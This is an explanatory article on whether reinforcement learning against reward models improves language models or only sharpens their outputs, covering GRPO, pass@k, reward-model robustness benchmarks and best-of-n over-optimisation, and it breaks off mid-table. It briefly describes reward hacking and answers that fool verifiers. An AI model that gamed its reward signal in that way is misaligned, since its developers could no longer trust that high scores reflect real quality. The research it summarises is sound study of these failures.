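# Reward models on unfamiliar inputs, and whether reinforcement learning against them improves a language model or only reshapes its outputs

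## What is the claim, and where does it come from?

A reward model is a neural network that takes in a question and an answer and outputs a number estimating how good the answer is. AI developers use reward models to train large language models by reinforcement learning. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. One training run may produce millions of answers, too many for people to grade by hand, so the score stands in for human judgment or for a check of correctness. Researchers call this score the proxy reward, and they call the quality the developers want the true reward.

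A reward model learns from a finite set of examples, and its scores are least trustworthy on inputs unlike those examples, which researchers call out of distribution. In February 2024, Shao, Wang and colleagues, from the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI and two Beijing universities, suggested in *DeepSeekMath* that this weakness could limit what reinforcement learning achieves. If the reward model is unreliable on unfamiliar questions and on answers found through elaborate search, training might only make the language model steadier at giving answers it could already give, without improving its underlying ability. The suggestion is a single sentence in a list of future directions at the end of the paper, which is mostly about building a small mathematics model.

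### Training the scorer

The usual recipe for chatbots starts from human comparisons. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it at OpenAI to build InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. They showed contractors between four and nine answers to the same prompt and asked for a ranking. Every ranking breaks down into pairs, each with a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. The reward model r scores both, and the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical account of paired contests, turns the gap between the scores into a probability:

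P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

Here x is the prompt and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a chance of about 73%, and a gap of 2 about 88%. The training loss is −log of the probability assigned to the preferred answer, averaged over the pairs, so training pushes that answer's score up relative to the other's. Because the loss depends only on the gap, adding 10 to every score would leave it unchanged, so a score on its own does not mark an answer as right or wrong.

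A reward model is far from perfect even on familiar material. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on the preferences of some groups of contractors, the models correctly predicted 72.4% of those contractors' preferences and 69.6% of new contractors' preferences. Some of the error arises because the contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

Mathematics allows another kind of label, because many problems have a known final answer. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) used two language models to write 15 solutions each to every training problem. Each solution got the label c = 1 if its final answer matched the key and c = 0 otherwise. The reward model learned to predict the label, with the loss −[c log p + (1 − c) log(1 − p)], where p is its estimated probability that the solution is correct. This rule counts a solution as correct even if it reaches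 the right answer by bad reasoning, and the researchers accepted that noise in the labels.

A network trained this way is an outcome reward model, which gives one score to a whole solution. Wang and colleagues also built a process reward model, which scores each step. They used no human graders. To label a step, they had a language model write eight continuations from that point and called the step good if at least one reached the right answer.

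A few lines of code can check a solution against an answer key. A network trained to imitate that check doesn't need the key after training, so it can also rank solutions to problems without a supplied answer. It also gives graded scores, where the check gives only yes or no. The drawback is that the network has learned only from particular models' solutions to particular problems.

### Training the language model against the scorer

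The language model under training is called the policy, written π. For each prompt x it defines a probability distribution over possible answers y. A copy from before reinforcement learning serves as the reference model, π₀. In its plain form, the objective of Ouyang and colleagues is to maximise the average, over prompts and the policy's own answers, of

r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

The first term favours answers that the reward model scores highly. The second penalises the policy for moving away from the reference model. An answer that has become ten times more likely than under the reference model incurs a penalty of β × 2.3, where 2.3 is the natural logarithm of ten. Averaged over the policy's answers, the logarithm is the KL divergence, which measures in nats how far the policy has drifted, and β sets the penalty per nat. The penalty is meant to limit over-optimisation, which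 is training past the point where increases in the proxy reward also increase the true reward. But it is steepest for answers to which the reference model gave almost no probability, so it favours reshuffling existing answers over finding new ones, however good the reward model is. This side effect matters for the DeepSeekMath conjecture.

The common algorithm at the time, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), needed an extra network, often as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. Shao and colleagues dispensed with it. Their method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of answers to the same question, scores them all, and gives answer i the advantage

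Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

In the simplest version, every token (roughly a word or word fragment) in the answer receives this same advantage. Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens with a negative one. A clipping rule limits the size of each update, and the KL penalty is a separate term in the objective rather than part of the reward.

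Suppose a reward model gives four answers the scores 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Scores of 0.51, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.49 give the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gaps. A reward model that can barely separate the answers therefore pushes the policy as hard as one that separates them sharply. On an unfamiliar question, small differences in score may be mostly noise, but training gives them as much weight as large ones.

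### Ways of counting success

Researchers often let a model answer a question many times, and they can count the result in several ways. In best-of-n, they sample n answers and keep the one the reward model scores highest. This uses the reward model without changing the policy.

Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) estimated it by drawing N samples per problem (N ≥ k), counting the c correct ones, and averaging 1 − C(N − c, k)/C(N, k) over the problems, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For each problem, the formula gives the chance that k samples picked at random from the N include a correct one. They described pass@k as the score when an oracle picks the best of k samples.

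Maj@k is the share of problems for which the most common of k sampled answers is correct. The idea comes from *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) and rests on the observation that faulty lines of reasoning are less likely than sound ones to agree on a final answer.

A language model can be capable of solving many more problems than it solves reliably. One of the programming models that Chen and colleagues tested solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample per problem. With 100 samples per problem, and unit tests to pick out a working program, it solved 77.5%.

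A hypothetical example shows how maj@k can rise while pass@k stays the same. Suppose a model answers a problem correctly 30% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. Majority voting over many samples will usually fail, but 64 samples will almost certainly include the right answer. After training, the model gives the right answer 50% of the time and the wrong one 30%. Majority voting now succeeds, but pass@64 is essentially unchanged because it was already close to 100%. Moving probability onto answers that were already likely, without adding new ones, is called sharpening.

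### The DeepSeekMath experiment

DeepSeekMath is a language model with seven billion parameters, small even for early 2024. Shao and colleagues first trained a base model on 500 billion tokens of text, mostly mathematics and code. They then used instruction tuning, in which the model learned to imitate 776,000 worked examples in English and Chinese. Finally, they trained it using reinforcement learning with GRPO.

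For that last stage they reused about 144,000 questions from the instruction-tuning data, all related to two English benchmarks, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). They trained the reward model from their own 7B base model. They built its training set by the *Math-Shepherd* recipe, so the labels came from checking final answers against a key. The policy generated 64 answers of up to 1,024 tokens for each question, and the KL coefficient β was 0.04.

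Accuracy with a single answer per question rose on every benchmark they reported:

| Benchmark | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (English, grade school) | 82.9% | 88.2% |
| MATH (English, competition) | 46.8% | 51.7% |
| MGSM-zh (Chinese, grade school) | 73.2% | 79.6% |
| CMATH (Chinese, elementary school) | 84.6% | 88.8% |

The policy improved on Chinese questions even though the reinforcement learning stage used only English ones, so the reward model never scored Chinese questions during training. What the policy learned therefore carried over to questions on which it had not been rewarded. The conjecture, however, concerns the reward model's ability to judge new questions, which is separate from the policy's ability to answer them.

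Shao and colleagues then asked why the training had worked. They sampled repeatedly from the model before and after reinforcement learning, at a temperature of 0.7 (temperature controls how varied the samples are), and found that maj@k on GSM8K and MATH had improved but pass@k had not. They concluded that the gain seemed to come from "boosting the correct response from TopK" rather than from better fundamental capabilities. In their interpretation, training raised the probability of right answers that were already among the model's likely outputs. This assumes that pass@k measures ability, which other researchers dispute.

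The comparison was between the model trained with reinforcement learning and the instruction-tuned model, which had already seen worked solutions to the questions that reinforcement learning reused. The flat pass@k curve therefore measures what reinforcement learning added to the instruction-tuned model, not what the same training would have added to the base model.

The paper also does not isolate the reward model's contribution. In a side experiment with a 1.3B model, GRPO with a reward model beat a simpler method that used the answer key directly. But the simpler method reinforced all correct answers equally and did not penalise wrong ones. GRPO's better result could have come from its penalties, its graded scores, or both.

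### The conjecture

The sentence itself appears among three proposals for better reward functions. The reward model, Shao and colleagues wrote, must be "effectively generalized to handle out-of-distribution questions and advanced decoding outputs". If it is not, they continued, reinforcement learning "may merely stabilize the distribution of LLMs" and leave the models' "fundamental capabilities" no better than before. (LLMs are large language models.)

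Decoding turns a model's probabilities into text. DeepSeekMath used nucleus sampling, which draws each token at random from the most probable candidates. The researchers called methods such as tree search "advanced" decoding, and gave *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) as an example. In that method, the language model proposes several next steps, rates each partial solution, keeps the promising ones and drops or backtracks from the rest.

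One of the test tasks was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers into an expression that equals 24. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, proposed equations and rated each partial solution as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", and the search kept the five best at each step. The search solved 74% of the games, against 4% when GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning in a single pass. Answers from such a search have gone through several rounds of selection, so a reward model trained on ordinary samples may have had few like them in its training data.

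A few lines before this sentence, the researchers suggested two other causes for the flat pass@k, the reused questions and the plain nucleus sampling. They called these choices "a potential reason that our RL pipeline only improves the Maj@K performance" and planned to try out-of-distribution questions together with tree search. Both changes would give the reward model inputs it had not been trained on. The most natural reading of the conjecture is therefore that new questions and better search will help only if the reward model can score those unfamiliar inputs accurately.

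In the DeepSeekMath run, the reward model scored ordinary samples on GSM8K-like and MATH-like questions, which were close to its training data, and Pass@k still stayed flat. If anything, this suggests that sharpening can happen even when the reward model's inputs are familiar, so the result is not evidence that unfamiliar inputs cause it. Shao and colleagues ran no experiment that varied how well the reward model generalised, and none that used new questions or tree search. They offered the conjecture as a direction for research and hedged it with "may".

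Four separate claims are folded into the sentence, and some could hold while others fail:

- A reward model scores badly on questions unlike those it learned from.
- It scores badly on answers that came out of a search.
- Reinforcement learning against such a reward model does no more than concentrate probability on answers the policy already favoured.
- With a reward model that coped, the same training would have added ability.

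Questions and answers can differ from a reward model's training data in several ways. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, lists harder problems, different question formats, and answers written by a different family of language models from the one that supplied the training data. A reward model might remain accurate under one of these changes but not another.

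Unfamiliar answers can also arise without a search. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) point out in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that the policy moves further from the reward model's data as training proceeds, so the reward model has to extrapolate. Some developers therefore retrain the reward model during training, and Shao and colleagues tried two rounds of this.

The claim about concentrating probability is the least obvious of the four, because a bad reward signal could also make the policy worse. Lambert's *Over Optimization* describes how, in such a run, the reward model's score typically keeps climbing while the quality of the answers peaks and then declines. Merely concentrating probability would be a milder outcome. Which outcome follows presumably depends on the kind of error. Random mistakes that cancel out over many answers should do less damage than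 an error tied to some feature, such as length or a confident tone, that the policy can learn to produce.

The obvious way to investigate the counterfactual claim that a better scorer would have added ability is to remove the learned scorer. DeepSeek did so within a year, though for other reasons. It kept GRPO but used rules to reward reasoning problems, checking the final answer or running test cases (*DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI, 2025). It had found that neural reward models were open to reward hacking (policies collecting high scores without doing the task well) in large-scale training, and that retraining them was expensive. It kept learned reward models for general requests, which rules could not score.

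Single-answer accuracy on AIME 2024, a hard American school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% for the version trained purely by reinforcement learning. This gain is much larger than DeepSeekMath's, but both sharpening and new ability raise single-answer accuracy, so we can't tell from the gain which one occurred.

Rules of this kind work only when there is a final answer to check. A proof often has none, and a correct final answer does not guarantee correct reasoning, so Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) returned to a learned scorer in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. They trained a language model to find faults in proofs, used its verdicts as the reward, and kept improving it as the proofs got harder to judge. The resulting system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

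## How well do reward models judge questions and answers unlike their training data?

The DeepSeekMath conjecture starts from a concern that reward models become unreliable on unfamiliar inputs. Researchers can test this without reinforcement learning by giving a trained reward model new kinds of input and counting its mistakes. How much accuracy falls depends heavily on what is new about the input. A harder algebra problem is a new question in a familiar subject, while a history question may need different knowledge and different standards. Translating a solution into French or rewriting it as bullet points changes its wording or format but not its content. A solution by another company's language model may differ in length, structure and typical mistakes all at once.

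### Accuracy and calibration

The usual test is a set of answer pairs in which people, a strong language model or a correctness check has marked the better answer. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the better answer the higher score. Random guessing would get 50%, so a reward model at 50% provides no useful guidance on that test, and one well below 50% is misleading. If the test offers one good answer and three bad ones, random guessing would get 25%.

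Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. A score gap of 1 implies 73% confidence, so a calibrated reward model is right on about 73% of the pairs with that gap. To measure the mismatch, researchers sort the pairs into bins by confidence, usually ten, and compute the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (share of pairs in bin m) × | average confidence in bin m − accuracy in bin m |

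Good calibration doesn't make a reward model useful. One that gave every answer the same score would have 50% confidence, 50% accuracy and no calibration error.

### Altered questions and altered answers

An early baseline comes from the data-labelling company Scale AI, where LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, changed questions and answers separately. They took an open-source reward model built on DeBERTa, a network that reads text but does not write it. Their test consisted of pairs of English summaries, with the text to summarise as the prompt. They machine-translated the prompts, the summaries or both into French, German and Spanish, and averaged over the three languages:

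| Prompt | Summaries | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Foreign prompts cost 2 points of accuracy and foreign summaries cost more than 6. (The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* gives the 65.7% as the effect of random word changes, but it belongs to the translated summaries.)

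In a second experiment, LeVine and colleagues randomly inserted, deleted or replaced words at varying rates. At a rate of 25%, "this relationship" became "this juryman vasty relationship". Accuracy again fell more when they altered the answers than when they altered the prompts. On lightly scrambled answers, accuracy fell faster than confidence, which left the reward model overconfident. With heavier scrambling, confidence fell too, and calibration ended up better than on normal text. The overconfidence on lightly scrambled answers is a problem for reinforcement learning, because a policy drifts away from familiar answers gradually.

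Even completely random prompts reduced accuracy less than the researchers expected. A reward model that can rank summaries without a readable source text must rely largely on the summaries themselves, perhaps on how fluent or detailed they are.

Random word changes are a limited test. LeVine and colleagues did not claim that they represent any real-world shift, and warned that the original label may no longer hold when many words are changed. If both summaries are just random words, neither is better, so a reward model's failure to choose between them isn't an error. A policy under training writes fluent text, and its unfamiliar answers are more likely to be padded, oddly formatted or confidently wrong. Tests on randomly changed text reveal little about how a reward model scores such answers. The experiment also covered only one reward model on one task.

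The same researchers tried to detect unfamiliar inputs from the two scores alone, using −log(e^r₁ + e^r₂), which treats a pair with two low scores as unfamiliar. Given one ordinary pair and one translated pair, this method would pick out the translated one about 73% of the time when the summaries were translated and 63% when the prompts were, compared with 50% by chance. Bradley-Terry training depends only on the difference between the two scores, not their overall level, which may be why the level is a weak sign of unfamiliar input.

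### Surface cues

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) made more realistic changes. They altered RewardBench, a widely used set of test pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning, in 28 ways that should not affect which answer is better. These ranged from mild changes, such as paraphrases and typing errors, to deliberately misleading ones, such as adding the comment "# bad" after every line of the correct program. The accuracy of a reward model they trained in the standard way fell from 86.6% to 65.9% on the reasoning pairs and from 93.6% to 78.3% on the easier chat pairs. Paraphrasing alone lowered accuracy by about 5 points in each case, so most of the loss came from the stranger changes.

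The mathematics pairs gave the clearest evidence of a shortcut. In RewardBench, every correct solution had its final answer in a typeset box, and every wrong solution had it under the heading "Answer". When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy could drop from over 95% to 73%, so part of the original score had come from the format. The ordinary test could not show this because format and correctness always went together.

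Human comparisons are expensive, so training sets are usually small, and Wu and colleagues argue that this makes it easy for a reward model to learn to reward incidental features of style. For example, if the preferred answers in the training data tend to be longer, a reward model can do well on similar data by favouring length, but it will then misjudge comparisons in which the longer answer is worse.

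### A language model as its own reward model

Some reward models depend on wording more than others, and a small design choice can make the difference. The standard design, an explicit reward model, adds a separate score head to a language model. The network condenses the prompt x and answer y into a list of numbers h(x, y), called a hidden representation, and the score is a weighted sum of those numbers. An implicit reward model has no such head. Its score comes from the language model's own probabilities:

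r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

An answer scores highly if training has made it more probable than it was under the reference model. This scorer is a by-product of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains a language model directly on preference pairs.

In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues at Apple (2024) trained explicit and implicit reward models on the same preference data. The two kinds were about equally accurate on familiar data, but on other datasets the implicit models were about 3 points less accurate on average and up to 7 points less accurate. The researchers then used each kind to label new answers for two further rounds of DPO on a small language model. The language model trained with the explicit reward model's labels beat GPT-4's answers 13.9% of the time, compared with 11.1% for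 the one trained with the implicit reward model's labels.

*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence against one proposed explanation, that an implicit reward model has a harder job because it must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. The test used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. These are hard to find but easy to check. On new networks, the implicit model distinguished valid routes from invalid ones 99.3% of the time, slightly better than the explicit model, even though it could not produce a single valid route.

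Their own explanation concerns what a single training step does to the scores of other answers. Suppose the step favours y⁺ over y⁻ for prompt x. If the hidden representations stay fixed, the explicit score of some other answer ȳ to a prompt x̄ changes in proportion to

⟨ h(x̄, ȳ), h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻) ⟩

The brackets denote an inner product, which is large when two lists of numbers point in similar directions. The score of ȳ therefore rises if its representation is more similar to the preferred answer's than to the rejected answer's. Representations tend to capture meaning, so the score of a paraphrase of y⁺ tends to rise too. The implicit score also depends on which tokens the answers share. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so making "yes" more likely can make "certainly" less likely, even if they mean the same thing. Training can thus lower the implicit score of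 a good answer because its words differ from those of the preferred answer.

Razin and colleagues showed this with prompts that asked whether a language model agreed with a statement. They trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer a few phrases of agreement over a few phrases of disagreement, and both kinds ranked those phrases perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the phrases, the explicit models still scored 100%, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time. This is far below chance, so training had made the implicit models favor the paraphrased disagreements.

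They then trained both kinds on realistic data, using six language models with one to eight billion parameters, and averaged the accuracies:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New chat pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Chat pairs with answers paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | New pairs from the same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
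| Mathematics | Mathematics pairs from RewardBench | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit models trained on mathematics fell from near-perfect accuracy to roughly chance on another set of mathematics pairs. But implicit models did better than explicit ones when trained on chat and tested on mathematics and code, and Razin and colleagues left the reason open. Lin and colleagues had found the opposite for one small model trained on the same chat dataset. Its explicit version scored 83.0% on RewardBench's reasoning pairs, and its implicit version scored 71.7%. It is safe to conclude that implicit models are more sensitive to wording, but it is unsettled whether they do better or worse than explicit ones on a new subject.

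### New subjects and new authors

The last row of the table has the most serious implication for the conjecture, because it shows that an explicit reward model can be 97% accurate on mathematics and no better than chance on chat and code. This is not very surprising, since training on mathematics does not teach a reward model what makes a chat answer helpful. Reward models do better on subjects closer to their training data. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* cites work in which a process reward model trained on mathematics transfers to physics and chemistry but performs much worse in psychology and history.

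A low score on a new dataset does not always mean poor generalisation, since the dataset may simply be harder. Lin and colleagues' results allow a fairer comparison, in which reward models with different training data take the same test. These are the accuracies for explicit reward models built on Gemma-2B, a small Google model:

| Training data | Tested on HH-RLHF | Tested on UltraFeedback | Tested on Chatbot Arena |
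|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 70.4% | 63.9% | 67.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 58.0% | 77.7% | 74.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | 54.2% | 66.2% | 74.1% |

On HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations with Anthropic's Claude, reward models trained on other data score 12 to 16 points lower than one trained on HH-RLHF itself. On Chatbot Arena, a collection of conversations with many chatbots, the reward model trained on UltraFeedback does as well as the one trained on Chatbot Arena. UltraFeedback is about 15 times larger and draws its prompts from many sources, so it probably includes many similar prompts. People labelled HH-RLHF and GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback, so some of the apparent errors may be differences in taste.

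Reward models seem to handle attempts by an unfamiliar model better than unfamiliar tasks. *Divergent Paths* (2026) describes a scorer for AI agents that learns to separate successful attempts at a task from failed ones. After training on data from a single language model, the scorer had a 0.795 chance of ranking a successful attempt above a failed one for attempts by a model it had not seen. Training on data from two models raised this to 0.835, close to the figure of about 0.86 for familiar models. But on unseen benchmarks, the trained scorer did no better than an untrained network, however many benchmarks it had learned from.

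A reward model's accuracy also depends on how difficult the problems are within a subject. The survey reports that process reward models trained on GSM8K or MATH lose accuracy on competition problems such as those in AIME. But in one experiment it describes, weighting votes by the scores of reward models trained only on easier problems beat plain majority voting on harder ones by 8 to 10%. A reward model can get worse on unfamiliar questions and still be accurate enough to be useful, a possibility that the conjecture's wording omits.

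Generative reward models, which write a critique before giving a verdict, usually judge unfamiliar inputs better than networks that output only a number. In one comparison in the survey, both kinds had the same base model and chose among 32 answers to unfamiliar physics questions. The generative one raised the accuracy of the chosen answers from about 64% to 73%. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) finds a similar pattern in value models, which predict how much reward a partly written answer will eventually earn. The generative version's advantage grew as problems became less like the training problems, and on AIME 2024 it cut the squared error by more than half.

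Writing a critique doesn't solve the problem, though. *RM-OPD* (2026) reports on generative reward models trained in three specialist domains and then tested on ordinary chat pairs. The specialist training barely affected their judgment of chat. They scored 58% or 61%, depending on the training method, compared with 59% before that training.

### Changed preferences

An answer's quality can also depend on who is asking. A lawyer and a teenager may both want a definition of armed robbery, but the best answer for one could be poor for the other. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) built a benchmark of 1,097 such cases. For each case, language models wrote four answers that differed in features such as formality, length and technicality. They then wrote four prompts, each designed to make a different answer the best fit, and two paraphrases of each prompt.

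The design directly tests whether a reward model uses the prompt, which LeVine and colleagues' results with random prompts had put in doubt. A reward model that ignored the prompt would rank the four answers the same way every time, so it would get 50% of the pairs right and choose the best of the four 25% of the time. Across 24 reward models, the best results were 70.0% on pairs and 49.3% on choosing among four. The best models do use the prompt, but they still miss the intended answer about half the time when choosing among four.

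The gap between explicit and implicit models appears here too. Zhou and Li compared two versions of Tulu 3, an open language model, and found that the explicit reward model judged 62.7% of pairs correctly, while the DPO version judged 55.4% correctly.

Paraphrasing the prompt often changed the ranking. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the most accurate reward model on pairs, gave the same order for all three wordings in 58% of cases. Qwen3-235B, a much larger language model that Zhou and Li asked to rank all four answers at once, did so in only 16%. They attribute its low consistency to the format, because four answers have 24 possible orders and a small change in wording can move a model from one to another. The measure is strict, because swapping two unsuitable answers counts as a failure even if the best answer stays first.

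Language models wrote both the prompts and the answers in this benchmark, and other language models did most of the checking, so some of the choices labeled correct may be debatable. Zhou and Li also acknowledge that human-written material might produce a different ranking of reward models.

### Why test accuracy can overstate a reward model's value in training

Reward models' accuracy on a benchmark depends on its format and on how new its prompts are. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) replaced most of the familiar prompts with unpublished ones from real users and tested whether reward models could pick the one correct answer among four (with a separate scoring rule for questions that have several correct answers). Leading models scored at least 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. The new format is harder in itself, so the drop can't all be attributed to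 unfamiliar prompts. A reward model that picks the correct answer in 90% of pairwise comparisons would rank it above three wrong answers only 73% of the time if its errors were independent (0.9³ ≈ 0.73).

More seriously, accuracy on a fixed test set can understate a flaw's effect during training, because training changes the answers being judged. Suppose a reward model overrates answers that end by claiming to have double-checked the result, and 1% of the answers in a test set do so. Only about 2% of random pairs include such an answer, so the flaw can lower accuracy by at most about 2 percentage points. During training, however, those answers receive high rewards, so the policy writes more of them and the flaw affects a growing share of comparisons. Selecting the highest-scoring answer from many candidates can also favor these answers, even without training.

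*Reward Model Underspecification in Language Model Alignment* shows that reward models with similar accuracy on familiar data can give very different rewards to a trained policy's outputs. These rewards depended strongly on the random seed used in pretraining, which comes before any training on preferences. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) measured the effect on policies by optimising the same starting policy against different reward models. Higher accuracy generally went with better policies, but policies trained on reward models of similar accuracy still varied considerably in quality. Accuracy predicted the results of best-of-n better than those of PPO.

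Training may also require finer distinctions than benchmarks do. Benchmarks often pair answers from different language models, and those answers can differ in obvious ways. GRPO compares several answers to one question from a single policy, and these are likely to be much more alike. A reward model could do well on a benchmark by telling strong models' answers from weak models' answers, but that skill would be of little help in GRPO.

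Better tests narrow the gap between a reward model's score and the quality of the policy it produces. *RM-Bench* (2024) includes pairs in which the worse answer has the more attractive style. Reward models that did well on those pairs produced policies with less bias towards style. Malik and colleagues found that scores on their benchmark tracked best-of-n results closely but predicted PPO results less reliably, because those also depended on the match between reward model and policy. If the two came from different model families, the policy could be much worse despite the reward model's high score. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers against simply picking the top-ranked reward model.

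## What happens when search or careful decoding chooses the answers?

A reward model can rank ordinary answers well and still choose badly from thousands of them. Search generates many candidates and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Some candidates score highly because they are right, and others because the reward model overrates them. As the number of candidates grows, it becomes more likely that a wrong answer will score above every correct one and be returned. The DeepSeekMath conjecture covers this danger with the phrase "advanced decoding outputs".

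Papers on search usually call the reward model a verifier, because search uses it to pick out correct solutions rather than to train a policy.

### The best-of-n trap

Suppose a language model answers a problem correctly 20% of the time. One answer in a thousand is a wrong answer that the reward model scores above everything else. The reward model ranks the rest properly, with every correct answer above every ordinary wrong one. Best-of-n then succeeds if the n samples include at least one correct answer and no overrated one. The chance of drawing no overrated answer is 0.999ⁿ. Subtracting the chance that all n samples are ordinary wrong answers gives

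accuracy = 0.999ⁿ − 0.799ⁿ

| Samples (n) | Best-of-n accuracy | Chance that at least one sample is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 67% | 67% |
| 20 | 97% | 99% |
| 100 | 90% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 100% |

Best-of-n accuracy peaks at about 24 samples. Beyond about 1,600, it is lower than the accuracy of a single sample. A batch of 1,000 samples contains around 200 correct answers, yet 63% of the time the reward model gives a wrong answer a higher score than any of them.

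On random pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, the same reward model would be right 99.9% of the time.

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), from OpenAI, reported a fall of this kind. It introduced the GSM8K benchmark and trained a verifier for it. The researchers sampled 100 solutions to each training problem from a fine-tuned language model and labelled each by whether its final answer was correct, as *Math-Shepherd* did later. On test problems, the verifier chose among many new solutions. With six-billion-parameter models, accuracy rose up to about 400 solutions per problem and then began to fall. The researchers attributed the fall to the risk of finding "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier", and generally used 100 solutions per test problem.

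The test problems resembled the training problems, and the solutions came from the same language model that had supplied the training data. Selection alone was therefore enough to find answers that the verifier misjudged.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, give a general account of best-of-n as a comparison between the top score among the correct answers and the top score among the wrong ones. Going from one sample to two improves accuracy exactly when ranking accuracy, the chance that a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one, is more than half. With many samples, the result depends on the rare, extremely high scores in the upper tails of the two score distributions.

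Suppose that both sets of scores follow bell curves, with means μ_c for correct and μ_w for wrong answers and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. The highest of n draws from a bell curve is roughly μ + σ√(2 log n), so the set with the larger spread eventually wins, whatever the means. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers' scores are more spread out, accuracy first rises and then falls. Setting the two maxima equal gives the approximate number of samples at which the wrong answers catch up:

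n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

This number is very sensitive to the spreads. If the means differ by 1, n* is about 7 when the standard deviations differ by 0.5 and about 3,000 when they differ by 0.25. A reward model may therefore look safe at the sample sizes its developers tried and fail at slightly larger ones, or it may never fail at any size they could practically use. Yano and colleagues found that scores from real reward models were consistent with the theory, though n* gives only a rough scale for the peak.

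When a pass-or-fail check chooses the answer, accuracy levels off with more sampling instead of falling. Suppose a model writes a correct program 20% of the time, and the unit tests pass every correct program and 5% of the wrong ones. Then 83% of the programs that pass are correct, and sampling until one passes can't raise that figure. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) describes work by Stroebl and colleagues (2024) that found such a limit for programming and concluded that the best number of attempts is often small.

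### Search through unfinished solutions

Best-of-n applies the reward model once, to finished answers. Tree search and beam search, a simpler related method, apply it after every step, so a scoring mistake at any step can discard solutions that would have worked.

*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compares step-level beam search with repeated sampling. In beam search, the language model writes several possible first steps and a scorer rates them. The search keeps the best b, the model writes eight continuations of each, and the scorer rates those, repeating until there are b finished solutions. In repeated sampling, the model writes b complete solutions without a scorer. The comparison uses pass@k, with k equal to b.

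The experiments used two language models, Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, and two kinds of scorer. An outcome scorer estimates the chance that an unfinished solution will reach the right answer. A process scorer is a process reward model, here trained on the public *Math-Shepherd* data.

Search was far better than repeated sampling when it produced only one solution. On GSM8K with the process scorer, it led by more than 20 percentage points, but the lead had disappeared by 16 solutions, and at 32 search was about 5 points behind. On MATH, repeated sampling overtook search with the outcome scorer at four solutions and led by about 20 points at 32.

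The MATH benchmark grades its problems from level 1 (easiest) to level 5. Yu and colleagues also repeated the experiment with level 4 or level 5 left out of the training data. The table gives search's lead over repeated sampling, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath 7B:

| Test problems | Outcome scorer, 1 solution | Outcome scorer, 32 solutions | Process scorer, 1 solution | Process scorer, 32 solutions |
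|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 4, left out of training | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 5, left out of training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

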